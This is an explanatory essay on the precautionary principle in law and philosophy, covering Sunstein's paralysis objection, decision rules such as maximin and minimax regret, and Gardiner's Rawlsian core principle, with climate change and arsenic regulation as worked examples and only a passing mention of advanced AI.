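# The Precautionary Principle: Sunstein's Paralysis Objection, Gardiner's Core Principle and Advanced AI

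## Precautionary principles and choice without probabilities

The precautionary principle, found in both law and philosophy, holds that people should guard against a serious danger before anyone has proved that the danger is real. It is meant to guide decisions about activities that might cause disaster when nobody can say how likely that is. Suppose a company wants to sell a new pesticide. Some biologists suspect that it will wipe out fish in the rivers it drains into, others doubt it, and the studies that would settle the matter will take ten years, but the regulator has to decide this year. If she allows the pesticide until there is proof of harm, the fish may be gone by then, but if she bans it, she may needlessly deprive farmers of something useful.

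The precautionary principle entered law through environmental policy. Germany based its environmental policy on a *Vorsorgeprinzip*, or foresight principle, in the mid-1970s, and the United Nations adopted a version in its World Charter for Nature in 1982. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein noted variations on it in at least fourteen international documents. Much of the principle's appeal comes from cases in which governments acted too late, often because regulators disregarded possible harms until someone proved a causal link. Asbestos is the usual example. Tanja Rechnitzer writes in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* that by the time scientists had established that asbestos caused lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. People now also invoke precaution in arguments over whether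 to slow the development of advanced AI.

### The Rio and Wingspread texts

Comparing two short texts reveals most of the disagreement about what the principle requires. The first is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), which governments adopted at a conference in Rio de Janeiro. It says that where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", states are not to cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective steps against environmental degradation.

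Principle 15 is a modest commitment. It rules out scientific uncertainty alone as a reason for delay, but does not require any particular step. A minister may still decline to act by arguing that the measure costs too much, or that the damage would be minor or easy to reverse.

The Wingspread Statement is more demanding. In January 1998 the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) helped convene 32 scientists, lawyers, scholars and activists at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and published their statement in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). The statement calls for precaution against any threat of harm to human health or the environment, whether or not the harm would be serious or irreversible. It says precautionary measures "should be taken" even where some causal links remain unproven, and it does not mention cost-effectiveness. It also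 places the burden of proof on the "proponent of an activity, rather than the public".

The burden of proof determines which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive. A pesticide whose safety is unknown stays on sale if an official must show that it is dangerous before restricting it, but stays off the market if the maker must first show that it is safe. The burden also affects who looks for evidence. A company that must show safety before selling has a reason to run tests, while one that may sell until somebody proves harm has a reason not to investigate its own product.

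As Sunstein notes, how much a reversed burden of proof demands depends on what the maker has to show. According to Rechnitzer, the maker has to show safety up to some threshold, where previously the opponent had to show harm up to some threshold. Rechnitzer rejects as a misconception some critics' assumption that the maker would have to prove safety with absolute certainty, which would halt progress. The critics have some excuse, since SEHN wrote in its own account of the conference that those responsible for an activity "must vouch for its harmlessness". A similar choice arises over how much evidence of harm should justify action. In *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), a review of a century of environmental and health hazards, the European Environment Agency described a range from "reasonable grounds for concern" up to the criminal standard of "beyond reasonable doubt". The agency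 treated the choice between them as political, because it changes who bears the consequences of being wrong.

Sunstein arranges texts of this kind along a continuum. At one end, the *weak precautionary principle* holds that lack of full scientific certainty is not by itself a reason to postpone protective measures. Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration is the standard example. At the other end, the *strong precautionary principle* requires governments to regulate whenever an activity poses a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. Sunstein does require a minimum of scientific plausibility, so one person's unsupported alarm would not be enough. The Wingspread Statement lies some way towards the strong end, but it is not quite Sunstein's strong principle, because it does not declare cost irrelevant and it leaves open which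 measures to take.

A precautionary principle can be strict about when regulators must act but require only mild measures. The legal scholar Richard Stewart, whose classification Sunstein reports, distinguishes the claim that uncertainty should not block regulation from three more demanding positions. The first is that regulators should build in a margin of safety by keeping an activity below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm. The second is that they should require the best available technology for activities that might do substantial harm. The third and most severe is the only one that amounts to a ban, since it holds that regulators should prohibit such activities unless their proponents can show that they pose no appreciable risk.

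Sunstein regards the weak principle as a truism, useful mainly against people who demand unambiguous evidence before they will accept any cost. He cites a 1998 survey in which nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that, until we are sure global warming is a problem, we should take no steps that have economic costs. The philosopher Daniel Steel, author of *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), thinks that even the weak principle constrains how decisions are made. On his view, as Rechnitzer explains it, the principle rules out any decision method that would leave people doing nothing merely because they are uncertain. Cost-benefit analysis in its usual form needs numerical probabilities, so the principle is a reason not to rely on it where nobody can supply them. If Steel is right, even a government that has endorsed only the Rio wording needs another way to choose in such cases.

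### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

Decision theorists use the word "risk" more narrowly than most people do. For them, a person faces *risk* when she knows the possible outcomes and can give them probabilities, as at a roulette table. She faces *uncertainty* when she knows the possible outcomes but cannot give them reliable probabilities. Many writers call this "Knightian uncertainty", after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished it from risk in 1921. She faces *ignorance*, which is worse than either, when she does not even know all the possible outcomes.

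The European Environment Agency illustrates risk, uncertainty and ignorance with cases from the history of regulation. Asbestos has been a matter of risk since 1965, because the diseases it causes and their probabilities are known. Antibiotics in animal feed have been a matter of uncertainty since 1969, because scientists knew that the practice might produce resistance to those drugs in people, but not how probable this was. Before 1974, the effect of chlorofluorocarbons (gases used in refrigerators and spray cans) on the ozone layer was a matter of ignorance, because no one had considered that they might damage it.

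Asbestos appears a second time in the agency's table, under ignorance, for the years before 1959, when its link to the cancer mesothelioma was still unknown. So the three terms describe what people know about a danger at a given time, and the same danger can move from one category to another as evidence comes in. Many real cases also fall between the categories. A regulator may have a vague sense that one outcome is more likely than another but no number she would defend in public. Rechnitzer classes such cases under uncertainty, which seems sensible, since a vague sense of the odds is not much use in a calculation that needs exact figures.

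### Expected value, maximin and minimax regret

Under risk, where the probabilities of outcomes are known, the standard advice is to choose the option with the highest *expected value*, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Under uncertainty, those probabilities are not available, so writers on precaution have mostly turned to one of two rules that do not need them.

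*Maximin* (short for "maximise the minimum") is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. *Minimax regret* is the rule of choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the difference, in a given scenario, between what the chooser gets and the most she could have got in that scenario.

A small example from Rechnitzer's article shows how much the rules can differ. It has two options and two scenarios. The numbers in the scenario columns measure how good each outcome is, and the remaining columns follow from them.

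| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Worst outcome | Largest regret | Expected value if scenario 1 has probability 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 6.99 |
| Option 2 | 15 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 14.90 |

Someone who follows maximin compares the worst outcomes, 6 for option 1 and 5 for option 2, and takes option 1. Someone who follows minimax regret first works out each option's regret, which is how far it falls short of the best result available in each scenario. In scenario 1 the best result is 15, so option 1 falls short by 8 and option 2 by nothing. In scenario 2 the best result is 6, so option 1 falls short by nothing and option 2 by 1. The largest regret is 8 for option 1 and 1 for option 2, so she takes option 2.

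Now suppose the chooser learns that scenario 1 has a probability of 0.99. The expected value of option 1 is then 0.99 × 7 + 0.01 × 6 = 6.99, while that of option 2 is 0.99 × 15 + 0.01 × 5 = 14.90, more than twice as much. It would be absurd to stay with option 1 for the sake of one extra unit in a scenario that has a one in a hundred chance of occurring.

The rules also differ in how much a person must know to use them. Maximin requires only a ranking of the outcomes from best to worst. Minimax regret requires values that can be meaningfully subtracted from one another, because the size of the gaps matters. For example, changing the 15 in the table to 7.5 leaves the order of the four outcomes and the choice under maximin the same. But the largest regret for option 1 drops from 8 to 0.5, while that for option 2 remains 1, so the choice under minimax regret switches to option 1. Expected value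 requires both measurable values of this kind and probabilities. All three methods run into difficulty under ignorance, because the table is missing some of its columns.

Maximin is attractive for choices under uncertainty because it requires little information, and its focus on the worst outcome sounds like precaution. As a general rule, though, it seems far too cautious. If the 15 in the table were 15 million, option 1 would still be the maximin choice, because only the lowest figure in each row counts. The choice is also hard to justify in terms of probabilities. With the original numbers, option 1 has the higher expected value only if the probability of scenario 1 is below one in nine. A person who takes option 1 is therefore acting as if she were nearly 90 per cent sure of scenario 2, when she knows only that it might happen. The economist John Harsanyi argued in *Can the Maximin Principle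 Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), a critique of the political philosopher John Rawls, that the rule would lead to absurd decisions.

The verdict on maximin seems to change in some cases. Suppose the figures in the table count sacks of grain, and a household needs six sacks to survive the winter. With only five it would starve, and eight extra sacks in a good year are poor compensation for that risk, so Option 1 now looks sensible. Rechnitzer notes that her judgement that maximin is excessively cautious in the example assumes that the numbers measure value and that no important threshold lies between them.

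Uncertainty can be turned back into risk by treating scenarios as equally probable when nothing favours one over another, but the recommendation then depends on how the possibilities are divided. With two scenarios, option 2 has the higher expected value, 10 to 6.5. If scenario 2 is split into nine varieties, each with the same payoffs as before, scenario 1 becomes one possibility in ten. Option 1 then has the higher expected value, 6.1 to 6.0, although nobody has learned anything about the world. Rechnitzer also takes from the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson the worry that invented probabilities give people an illusion of control over situations they do not understand.

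Hansson also gives a case in which it is hard to say which choice is the cautious one. A lake appears to be dying, and nobody fully understands why. Adding iron acetate might save it, but the lake might also recover by itself or die regardless. The chemical would certainly harm the land animals that drink from the lake, though this is less bad than the lake's death. If the lake's death is valued at −12 and the harm to the animals at −5, the worst outcome of adding the chemical is −17, a dead lake and sick animals. The worst outcome of doing nothing is −12, so maximin favours doing nothing. The maximum regret from adding the chemical is 5, the harm done to the animals for no benefit. The maximum regret from doing nothing is 7, the difference between a dead lake (−12) and a lake saved at the animals' expense (−5), so minimax regret favours adding the chemical.

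Hansson favors maximin because, he argues, taking precautions means avoiding bad outcomes, especially the worst ones. Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke, writing on precaution in natural resource management, prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to the benefits lost under a cautious policy. Both positions are defensible, but Steel is surely right that a principle meant to guide policy cannot be identical to two rules that contradict each other.

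The lake also shows that a protective measure can itself do harm, which raises the question of whether precaution gives any guidance. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein argued that the strong precautionary principle gives none, because it forbids every option, including doing nothing. The household with its six sacks of grain raises the separate question of when it is reasonable to attend to the worst case, if doing so everywhere is absurd. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed an answer in "A Core Precautionary Principle" (2006), where he limited maximin to conditions drawn from Rawls.

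## Sunstein's argument that strong precaution forbids every option

The simplest criticism of strong precaution is that it costs too much, since a country that guards against every remote danger will soon run out of money. Sunstein finds some version of this convincing, but he thinks it overlooks something: a principle that demands precautions against every danger should also demand precautions against a poor and dim future. His own criticism, the paralysis objection, is that the principle gives no guidance at all. He made it in his 2003 article and again in *Laws of Fear*. It has two premises and a conclusion:

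1. The strong precautionary principle forbids any course of action that poses a plausible risk to health, safety or the environment, however speculative the evidence.
2. In the cases people argue about, every course of action poses such a risk, and so does doing nothing.
3. The strong precautionary principle therefore forbids every course of action, including doing nothing.

Most of Sunstein's examples support premise 2. The risk from a dangerous activity is obvious, so he has to show that regulating it poses a risk too. Regulation can do this by depriving people of benefits or by creating new dangers.

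Medicines are the familiar example of benefits lost to precaution. An agency that demands long trials protects patients from badly tested drugs, but other patients die waiting for drugs that would have saved them. Similarly, some people fear that genetically modified food will harm health and ecosystems, while others expect cheaper and more nutritious crops, such as golden rice, to prevent many deaths in poor countries. Even ground-level ozone, a pollutant that damages health at low concentrations, may protect people against cataracts and skin cancer.

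The new dangers are substitute risks, meaning dangers that a protective measure creates or increases. A country that bans nuclear power will probably burn more coal, which pollutes the air and warms the climate. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned most products containing asbestos in 1989, a federal appeals court objected that many of the likely substitutes also cause cancer. After the Chernobyl accident, the Soviet Union moved 400,000 people away from the fallout. Sunstein quotes a radiation specialist who thought the authorities should have compared the harm the relocation prevented with the anxiety, depression and suicides it caused.

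Sunstein concludes that no society can be highly precautionary about everything. Europe has been stricter than the United States about hormones in beef, while the United States has been stricter about mad cow disease in beef and donated blood. He thinks this selectiveness is logically necessary, whatever governments say about their general commitment to precaution.

### Arsenic in drinking water

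In 2001 the Bush administration had to decide whether to cut the limit on arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10, as the Clinton administration had sought to do. Scientists disagreed about how dangerous arsenic is at such low levels. Sunstein estimated that the stricter limit would save between 5 and 112 lives a year and cost more than $200 million a year. That is about $1.8 million per life if it saves 112 lives and $40 million if it saves 5.

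The strong principle forbids keeping the old limit, which might be killing more than a hundred people a year. But the stricter limit might kill people too. Christine Todd Whitman, then head of the EPA, said that the cost of removing arsenic had forced water companies to close in parts of the West and Midwest where it occurs naturally at 700 parts per billion or more. Their customers dug private wells and got worse water than before.

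The expense may itself be dangerous, because people with less money tend to be less healthy. Sunstein cites an estimate that every $7.25 million of regulatory spending leads to one death. At that rate, a $200 million rule would cause nearly 30 deaths a year, far more than the 5 it might prevent. A compromise limit of 20 or 30 parts per billion would carry some of each danger, so the strong principle forbids that too.

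The link between spending and deaths is the most doubtful part of the argument. Sunstein does not endorse any particular figure, and he cites economists who think such deaths possible but unlikely. This doubt hardly affects his point, because anyone who holds that speculative evidence is enough to condemn arsenic has to accept equally speculative evidence against the rule that limits it.

An official could still decide the arsenic case by comparing the risks on each side. If the stricter limit saves 112 lives and its cost causes 30 deaths, it is well worth adopting on health grounds, but not if it saves only 5. The official would want to know which end of the range is more credible and how many households would dig wells. The strong principle makes those questions irrelevant, because it condemns any option that poses a plausible danger, however small.

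### Why the principle seems to give guidance

Sunstein argues that strong precaution forbids every option, but many people still think it tells them what to do. He says this is because they notice some of the risks in a situation and miss the others, and he uses five findings from psychology to explain which ones they miss.

One is loss aversion, the tendency to dislike a loss more than one likes an equal gain. In experiments, people given a coffee mug or a chocolate bar valued it far more highly than people who had not been given one. The harms of a new technology look like losses from the present state, whereas the benefits that a ban would prevent are gains nobody has had yet. A belief that nature is benign has much the same effect, because people who hold it treat the natural state as the baseline and any human interference as a loss. Most people think natural chemicals are generally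 safer than man-made ones, but 85 per cent of toxicologists in one survey disagreed.

People also judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Sales of earthquake insurance jump after an earthquake and then decline as memories fade. Most people know that arsenic is a poison, but it takes several steps of reasoning to see that strict rules for nuclear plants could lead to more coal smoke.

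People sometimes barely consider probability. The psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked some participants what they would pay to avoid an experiment that might end in a $20 penalty, and others what they would pay to avoid one that might end in a short, painful electric shock. The median payment to avoid the penalty was $1 when its probability was 1 per cent and $18 when it was 99 per cent. For the shock, the medians were $7 and $10. This suggests that a vivid danger can frighten people almost as much when it is unlikely as when it is nearly certain.

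Sunstein's last mechanism, and in his view the largest in a way, is the neglect of side effects. The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner asked people to improve life in a computer-simulated region with problems such as poverty, sick cattle and a water shortage. Many, including highly educated professionals, produced calamities. They increased the herds without foreseeing overgrazing, or drilled wells without considering the effects on the environment and the food supply. The few who did well either took small, reversible steps or saw the full set of effects at once.

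These findings explain how someone could wrongly believe that strong precaution guides her, but they do not show that it gives no guidance. That claim still depends on the two premises. Biases also do not always make people too cautious. Sunstein grants that people are often unrealistically optimistic and that officials neglect distant dangers, so a defender could recommend strong precaution as a corrective even if it is flawed in theory.

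Sunstein accepts that this sometimes works, but he points out that precautions can also harm neglected people. By one projection, European limits on aflatoxin, a carcinogen that contaminates nuts and cereals, would prevent one death a year in the European Union, where about 33,000 people die of liver cancer annually. World Bank economists estimated that the same limits would cut African exports of cereals, dried fruit and nuts to the EU by 64 per cent, a harm to African farmers that a regulator thinking only about European consumers would miss.

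### Replies to the two premises

Premise 1 describes a more extreme principle than most advocates have written down. The Rio text applies only to serious or irreversible damage. The philosopher David Resnik's version, as reported in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls for "reasonable measures" against threats that are both plausible and serious. Even the strict statements that Sunstein quotes usually set some threshold of harm. In 2002 the president of Friends of the Earth told a US Senate subcommittee that governments should block activities until science shows they will do no significant damage. Sunstein replies that his definition fits the views of many of the principle's most enthusiastic supporters and, with modest changes, many legal texts.

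Adding a threshold doesn't fully solve the problem. In *The precaution controversy*, the opening chapter of his book, Steel considers the proposal that a danger should count only if the evidence for it reaches a fixed standard. The principle still forbids both the activity and the precaution against it whenever the precaution's side effects also meet that standard. A threshold for harm has the same problem, since a reactor accident and a hotter climate are both serious.

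A defender could adopt the weak principle instead, but it requires much less than most advocates of precaution wanted. Even if Steel is right that it is more than a truism, a regulator cannot use it to choose between arsenic limits of 50, 10 and 5 parts per billion. It only rules out keeping the limit at 50 merely because scientists still disagree about low doses.

Premise 2 is harder to attack than it looks. The philosopher Per Sandin suggested that precaution is always relative to a particular danger. On this view, a surgeon who prescribes antibiotics before an operation is taking a precaution against infection, and the spread of resistant bacteria is a separate matter. Steel objects that there is no good reason to ignore resistance when deciding how surgeons should prescribe. Sandin is in effect recommending the narrow view that Sunstein complains about.

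Other philosophers have appealed to the idea that it is worse to cause harm than to fail to prevent it. If so, the deaths a new pesticide causes might count for more than the deaths a ban fails to prevent. Steel points out that a government also acts when it regulates. The harm a regulation causes would then weigh more heavily than the harm it was meant to prevent, and the distinction would favour leaving industry alone.

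The more promising reply is that the dangers on one side may be greater than those on the other. Sunstein anticipates this reply in the case of global warming, where a defender of the principle might say that the risks of warming are far greater than the risks of cutting emissions. He does not object to this, but he thinks that a principle amended this way would lose most of what made it distinctive and come to resemble an ordinary weighing of benefits against costs.

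Steel tries to compare the dangers without turning the principle into cost-benefit analysis. He defines a version of the precautionary principle by a level of evidence, a level of harm and the precaution they jointly justify. He then requires *consistency*, meaning that the version used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it. If several precautions pass this test, he says regulators should prefer the cheapest.

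A version of the precautionary principle might ban any activity if there is some scientific evidence that it will do irreversible harm. If there is such evidence that a pesticide will wipe out a species of fish, and the worst effect of a ban is a few poor harvests, this version bans the pesticide and doesn't forbid the ban itself, because poor harvests are reversible. But a ban on nuclear power would itself be forbidden, because there is also evidence that burning more coal instead will do irreversible harm. The regulator would then need a version that forbids either nuclear power or the ban on it, but not both, perhaps by demanding stronger evidence or choosing a milder measure than a ban.

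Steel accepts that sometimes no version will work, and then precaution cannot justify the measure. An official who already knows what she wants can also manipulate his requirement by looking for thresholds that justify it. Still, the requirement answers the paralysis objection in cases like the pesticide, without using numerical probabilities.

Maximin avoids paralysis in another way. Strong precaution tests each option separately, so every option can fail. Maximin compares the options' worst outcomes and permits any option whose worst outcome is no worse than the others'. Any finite list has at least one such option, so maximin never forbids them all. If a reactor accident is less bad than the worst effects of burning coal, maximin permits nuclear power. If the two are equally bad, it permits both coal and nuclear power, and may not help in choosing between them.

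In 2003 Sunstein called the idea that precaution is really maximin "not an implausible suggestion", but he raised three objections. First, people who mean maximin should say so and compare it openly with the alternatives. Second, planning for worst cases would shift money towards the least understood dangers and away from dangers whose size is known. Third, since research often turns uncertainty into risk, it may be better to gather information than to respond to the worst case at once.

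In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson published a separate proof that precaution is incoherent, which does not depend on there being dangers on both sides. Rush Stewart explains the proof in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (2024). Peterson's mildest precautionary principle compares two options that could each end in an equally bad fatal outcome. It rejects the option with the greater chance of that outcome if neither chance is negligible and the difference is large enough. Peterson also assumes that a big enough improvement in the non-fatal outcomes can make up for some increase in the chance of the fatal one. The principle conflicts with this assumption because it then rejects an option that the assumption makes just as good as its rival. The philosopher Thomas Boyer-Kassem replied that the assumption begs the question, since anyone who accepts the principle already denies that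 fatal and non-fatal outcomes can be traded off in this way. Stewart shows that the conflict remains under a much weaker assumption, that in at least one such pair it is acceptable to choose the option more likely to end fatally. A defender of the principle can avoid the conflict by denying even this, but must then refuse every benefit, however large, that comes with an appreciably greater chance of a fatal outcome. The principle would then be harsh but not paralysing, because it never rejects both options in a pair.

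### The Anti-Catastrophe Principle

The 2003 article offered no replacement for the precautionary principle, but Sunstein (2005) proposed one in *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle*, the fifth chapter of *Laws of Fear*. He wrote that it makes sense to adopt an *Anti-Catastrophe Principle* when people face catastrophic dangers to which nobody can assign probabilities. Regulators in that position "might well do best to follow maximin". His example was global warming. If aggressive measures against it are justified, he argued, one reason is that it could be catastrophic and scientists cannot yet say how probable the worst outcomes are.

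This is a considerable concession from the precautionary principle's best-known critic. Sunstein's new principle recommends maximin by name, but its limits address much of his case against maximin from two years earlier. It covers only catastrophes, so it will not draw money towards every poorly understood danger, and it stops applying once research supplies the missing probabilities. Sunstein still words it cautiously, saying that regulators "might well" do best to follow maximin. The chapter treats irreversible harms and margins of safety as separate grounds for precaution.

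Sunstein developed the proposal in a law review article, "Irreversible and Catastrophic" (2006). He argued that when a harm would be irreversible and regulators know little about it, they should be willing to pay to keep their options open, much as an investor pays for the right to decide later. Suppose a forest is worth 100 as timber today and 90 next year, and there is a one in five chance that a survey will find a plant that makes the standing forest worth 300. Waiting for the survey yields 300 with probability 0.2 and 90 with probability 0.8, for an expected value of 132. Clearing the forest now yields only 100, so waiting is better even though the plant probably does not exist.

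But losses on the other side may be irreversible too. If the only sawmill will close for good unless it gets timber this year, waiting means nobody will ever sell the wood. The expected value of waiting falls to 0.2 × 300 = 60, and it is better to clear the forest now. Sunstein saw the same problem in climate policy. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a very long time, but a country that replaces its power stations cannot get its money back if the danger turns out to be small. A rule against doing anything irreversible would forbid both cutting emissions and continuing them, the same fault Sunstein found in strong precaution. He therefore treated irreversibility as a reason to pay something for flexibility, with the amount depending on the possible irreversible losses on each side.

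## Gardiner's conditions for guarding against the worst case

Gardiner's principle, published a year after Sunstein's Anti-Catastrophe Principle, also relies on maximin but is more specific about when to use it. Gardiner introduces the idea with an example that Sunstein (2024) quotes in full in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*. Option A brings either $100 or being shot, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Maximin favours B because its worst outcome is better than A's. B also seems sensible for someone who has no idea how likely each outcome is, since choosing it gives up only the chance of another $50.

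Rawls had already described what makes such a choice easy. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know what place they would have in it. He thought maximin was the right rule for that choice, though only a rule of thumb elsewhere, because of three features of the choosers' situation. Gardiner turned these into conditions for precaution and added a fourth:

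1. The chooser has no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. She cares very little, if at all, for what she might gain above the minimum that maximin secures (the care-little condition).
3. The options that maximin rejects have outcomes she could hardly accept.
4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

The Rawlsian Core Precautionary Principle (RCPP) says to follow maximin when all four conditions hold.

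Small changes to the example show what the conditions exclude. Suppose A is 99.99999 per cent likely to bring the $100, and B is equally likely to bring the slap. Sunstein thinks A might then be better, and the RCPP does not apply because the chooser knows the odds. Now suppose the odds are unknown again, but instead of $100, A offers the only medicine that will save the chooser's child. She cares greatly about that gain, so the care-little condition fails. If A's worst outcome is two slaps instead of a bullet, she can accept it, so condition 3 fails. Rechnitzer adds in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the minimum secured by maximin must itself be acceptable. B would not be a safe choice if its worst outcome were a broken neck.

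Condition 4 answers an objection from the philosopher Neil Manson, who pointed out that people can imagine a catastrophe on any side of a question. An opponent of a new crop can say it might start a plague, and a supporter can say that, without the crop, a famine might lead to nuclear war. If a bare possibility were enough, every option would have a catastrophic worst outcome and maximin would be useless. Gardiner therefore counts only credible threats, so he would disregard either story unless someone had evidence for it.

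Gardiner's everyday example is insurance. A homeowner cannot say how likely her house is to burn down, but she knows that houses do burn, and losing hers would ruin her. She can do without the money she would spend on the premium. She buys the policy, and few people would call her irrational.

The RCPP avoids the paralysis objection partly because maximin always permits at least one option. The conditions also stop it from recommending a precaution that is as dangerous as the original threat. If banning nuclear power could realistically cause a catastrophe because people would burn more coal, the ban does not secure an acceptable minimum, so the RCPP does not recommend it. But the RCPP does not recommend building the reactors either, because it applies only when its conditions are met. The regulator then has to decide on other grounds, perhaps by expected value if she can find probabilities.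 The RCPP therefore gives no guidance in many of the cases Sunstein used against strong precaution, where there are grave dangers on both sides.

Gardiner (2004) suggests in *Ethics and Global Climate Change* that critics who call precaution unreasonable are often really arguing that the conditions do not hold in the case at hand. If he is right, many disputes about the principle are about facts and values in particular cases.

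### Climate change as a test case

Gardiner's main example is climate change. He argues that the climate system is too complex for anyone to give reliable probabilities for the size, timing and distribution of the damage. In the 2004 article, however, he says that the probability of significant damage from gradual warming is either high or unknown. If it is high, there is a good case for acting even without maximin. For abrupt changes, he thinks the probabilities are unknown.

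Economists had estimated the costs of warming, but Gardiner thought their estimates depended too heavily on how much they discounted the future. He cited an example from Alex Dubgaard, in which all the real estate in Denmark is worth about $238 billion. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, losing it to the sea in 500 years would count as a loss of $6 today.

The unacceptable outcomes include a shutdown of the ocean circulation that supports the Gulf Stream. Some evidence suggested that such outcomes were realistic. The scientists Brian O'Neill and Michael Oppenheimer had proposed a limit of 2°C of warming above 1990 levels to protect the West Antarctic ice sheet, and a limit of 3°C in a century to keep the ocean circulation going. Gardiner used projections of 1.4°C to 5.8°C of warming over the century, so both limits fell within the forecast range.

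The care-little condition is the hardest to satisfy. Gardiner relies on a widely accepted estimate that stabilising emissions would cost "only" 2 per cent of world production. He says one might claim that people care little about gains of that size, at least relative to the possible catastrophe.

Gardiner advises governments to immediately make the changes in energy use that pay for themselves, and to adopt other low-cost measures as soon as possible. Beyond that, he finds it hard to say how to balance present needs against future ones. This caution fits the RCPP, because each further cut in emissions tends to cost more than the last, and at some point people will care a lot about what they are giving up.

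### Absurdity and triviality

Harsanyi argued against maximin with the case of a New Yorker choosing between two jobs. One is tedious, badly paid and in New York. The other is interesting and well paid, but she would have to fly to Chicago to take it. The worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is dying in a plane crash, so under maximin she should stay in New York.

This is a good objection to maximin as a general rule, but the case doesn't meet two of Gardiner's conditions, because the chance of a crash is known and very small, and the chooser cares a lot about having the better job. If she were boarding an experimental aircraft with no safety record, the chance of a crash would be unknown, but she would still care a lot about the job, so the case still wouldn't meet all the conditions.

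Other economists objected that only someone infinitely risk-averse would follow maximin. They argued that nobody would give up a 99.9999 per cent chance of great wealth to avoid a 0.0001 per cent chance of something terrible, if the alternative were likely to be very bad anyway. Sunstein calls this standard objection wrong because it relies on probabilities that the chooser is supposed not to know. But he thinks a version of it could work where people know that a probability lies within a narrow, low range, such as 0.02 to 0.05 per cent.

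He takes more seriously the complaint that the RCPP is trivial. People should obviously pay $1 to remove an unknown danger of catastrophe, but real precautions seldom cost so little. Sunstein argues that following maximin on climate change would make energy much more expensive and probably increase poverty and unemployment, so governments cannot claim to care "very little, if anything" for what they would lose. Similarly, removing the worst case for every pandemic might require people to stay at home indefinitely.

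The philosopher Lara Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, presents the difficulty as a dilemma. Maximin with the care-little condition does not apply to most policies, because their non-disastrous outcomes usually differ in ways that matter. But if the condition is dropped, governments that follow maximin must ignore those differences, which they should not do.

When Gardiner applies the care-little condition to climate change, he asks only whether the gains are small relative to a catastrophe. Nearly everything is, so almost any precaution passes, and the condition adds hardly anything to the requirement that the rejected outcomes be unacceptable. On Rawls's stricter wording, a cost of 2 per cent of world production probably fails, because most people care about 2 per cent of their income. Gardiner needs a reading between these two.

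The economist Jonathan Aldred's *Justifying precautionary policies* (2013) offers a reading based on incommensurability, the idea that some values cannot be weighed against each other on a single scale. As Rechnitzer explains it, people "care little" for gains when the possible loss is so bad that no gain could outweigh it. A parent may want a higher salary very much and still refuse to accept an unknown chance of her child's death for it. The principle can then apply even when the precaution is expensive, so its advice is no longer trivial. Aldred also treats the requirements as matters of degree. The greater the uncertainty, the less incommensurability is needed to justify precaution, and vice versa.

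His reply works best when a precaution means giving up only money or comfort. If more expensive energy would kill people who cannot heat their homes, there are deaths on both sides, and the argument that lives outweigh mere gains doesn't help. It therefore matters a great deal who makes the sacrifice. Gardiner quotes the philosopher Henry Shue's remark that even in an emergency "one pawns the jewellery before selling the blankets". The care-little condition is much easier to satisfy if rich countries fund emission cuts by giving up luxuries than if poor countries give up heating.

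But some precautionary principles fail even when some values cannot be compared. Stewart extends Peterson's incoherence proof to such cases. One principle he tests rules out the option more likely to end in death, but rules out neither option if the chances are equal. Suppose two gambles carry the same chance of death and otherwise pay either $10 or $20, but the second is more likely to pay $20. The second is plainly better, whether or not death and money can be compared, yet the principle does not rule out the first. Stewart acknowledges that a defender might use other considerations to choose between options with equal chances of death. Gardiner's principle is different from the one Stewart tests, but it also needs a way to break ties, since maximin treats options with the same worst outcome as equal.

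### Sunstein's two questions

In a proposal he presents as building on Rawls and Gardiner, Sunstein asks how bad the worst case is compared with other bad outcomes, and what is lost by choosing maximin. Suppose one option has a best outcome of 10 and a worst of −5, while another has a best of 15 and a worst of −6, and nobody knows the probabilities. Maximin favours the first option, but there is little reason to follow it if the difference between −5 and −6 hardly matters and 15 is much better than 10. Maximin is much more attractive if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death.

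Sunstein gives a similar example from regulation. Compared with a ban, allowing a new technology would at best bring $2 billion a year in net benefits and at worst lose $10 million. Maximin requires a ban. He thinks a regulator who can easily absorb the $10 million might reject the ban, and might even follow *maximax*, the rule of choosing the option with the best possible outcome.

What is lost matters even more when there are many dangers, because maximin can then divert money from preventing better-understood harms, as Sunstein objected in 2003. In his newer example, a society that pays to remove a long list of possible catastrophes may have nothing left for serious hazards with probabilities as high as 90 per cent. This cost is easy to miss in Gardiner's example, which looks at one danger at a time.

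Maximin only ranks outcomes, but answering Sunstein's questions requires at least a rough idea of how much better or worse one outcome is than another. Gardiner cannot really avoid this requirement either, since a chooser has to know how large the possible gains are before she can say she cares little about them. The main difference is that Gardiner's conditions either hold or fail, while the answers to Sunstein's questions vary by degree. Rawls was closer to Sunstein on this point than the list of conditions suggests, because he thought the case for maximin was strongest when all three features were present "to the highest degree".

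The test is least helpful when the worst case is terrible and avoiding it also means giving up a great deal. Sunstein says that no simple rule will settle the hardest cases, which require judgement. He still considers strong protective measures reasonable where the probability of a real catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

### Realistic outcomes without probabilities

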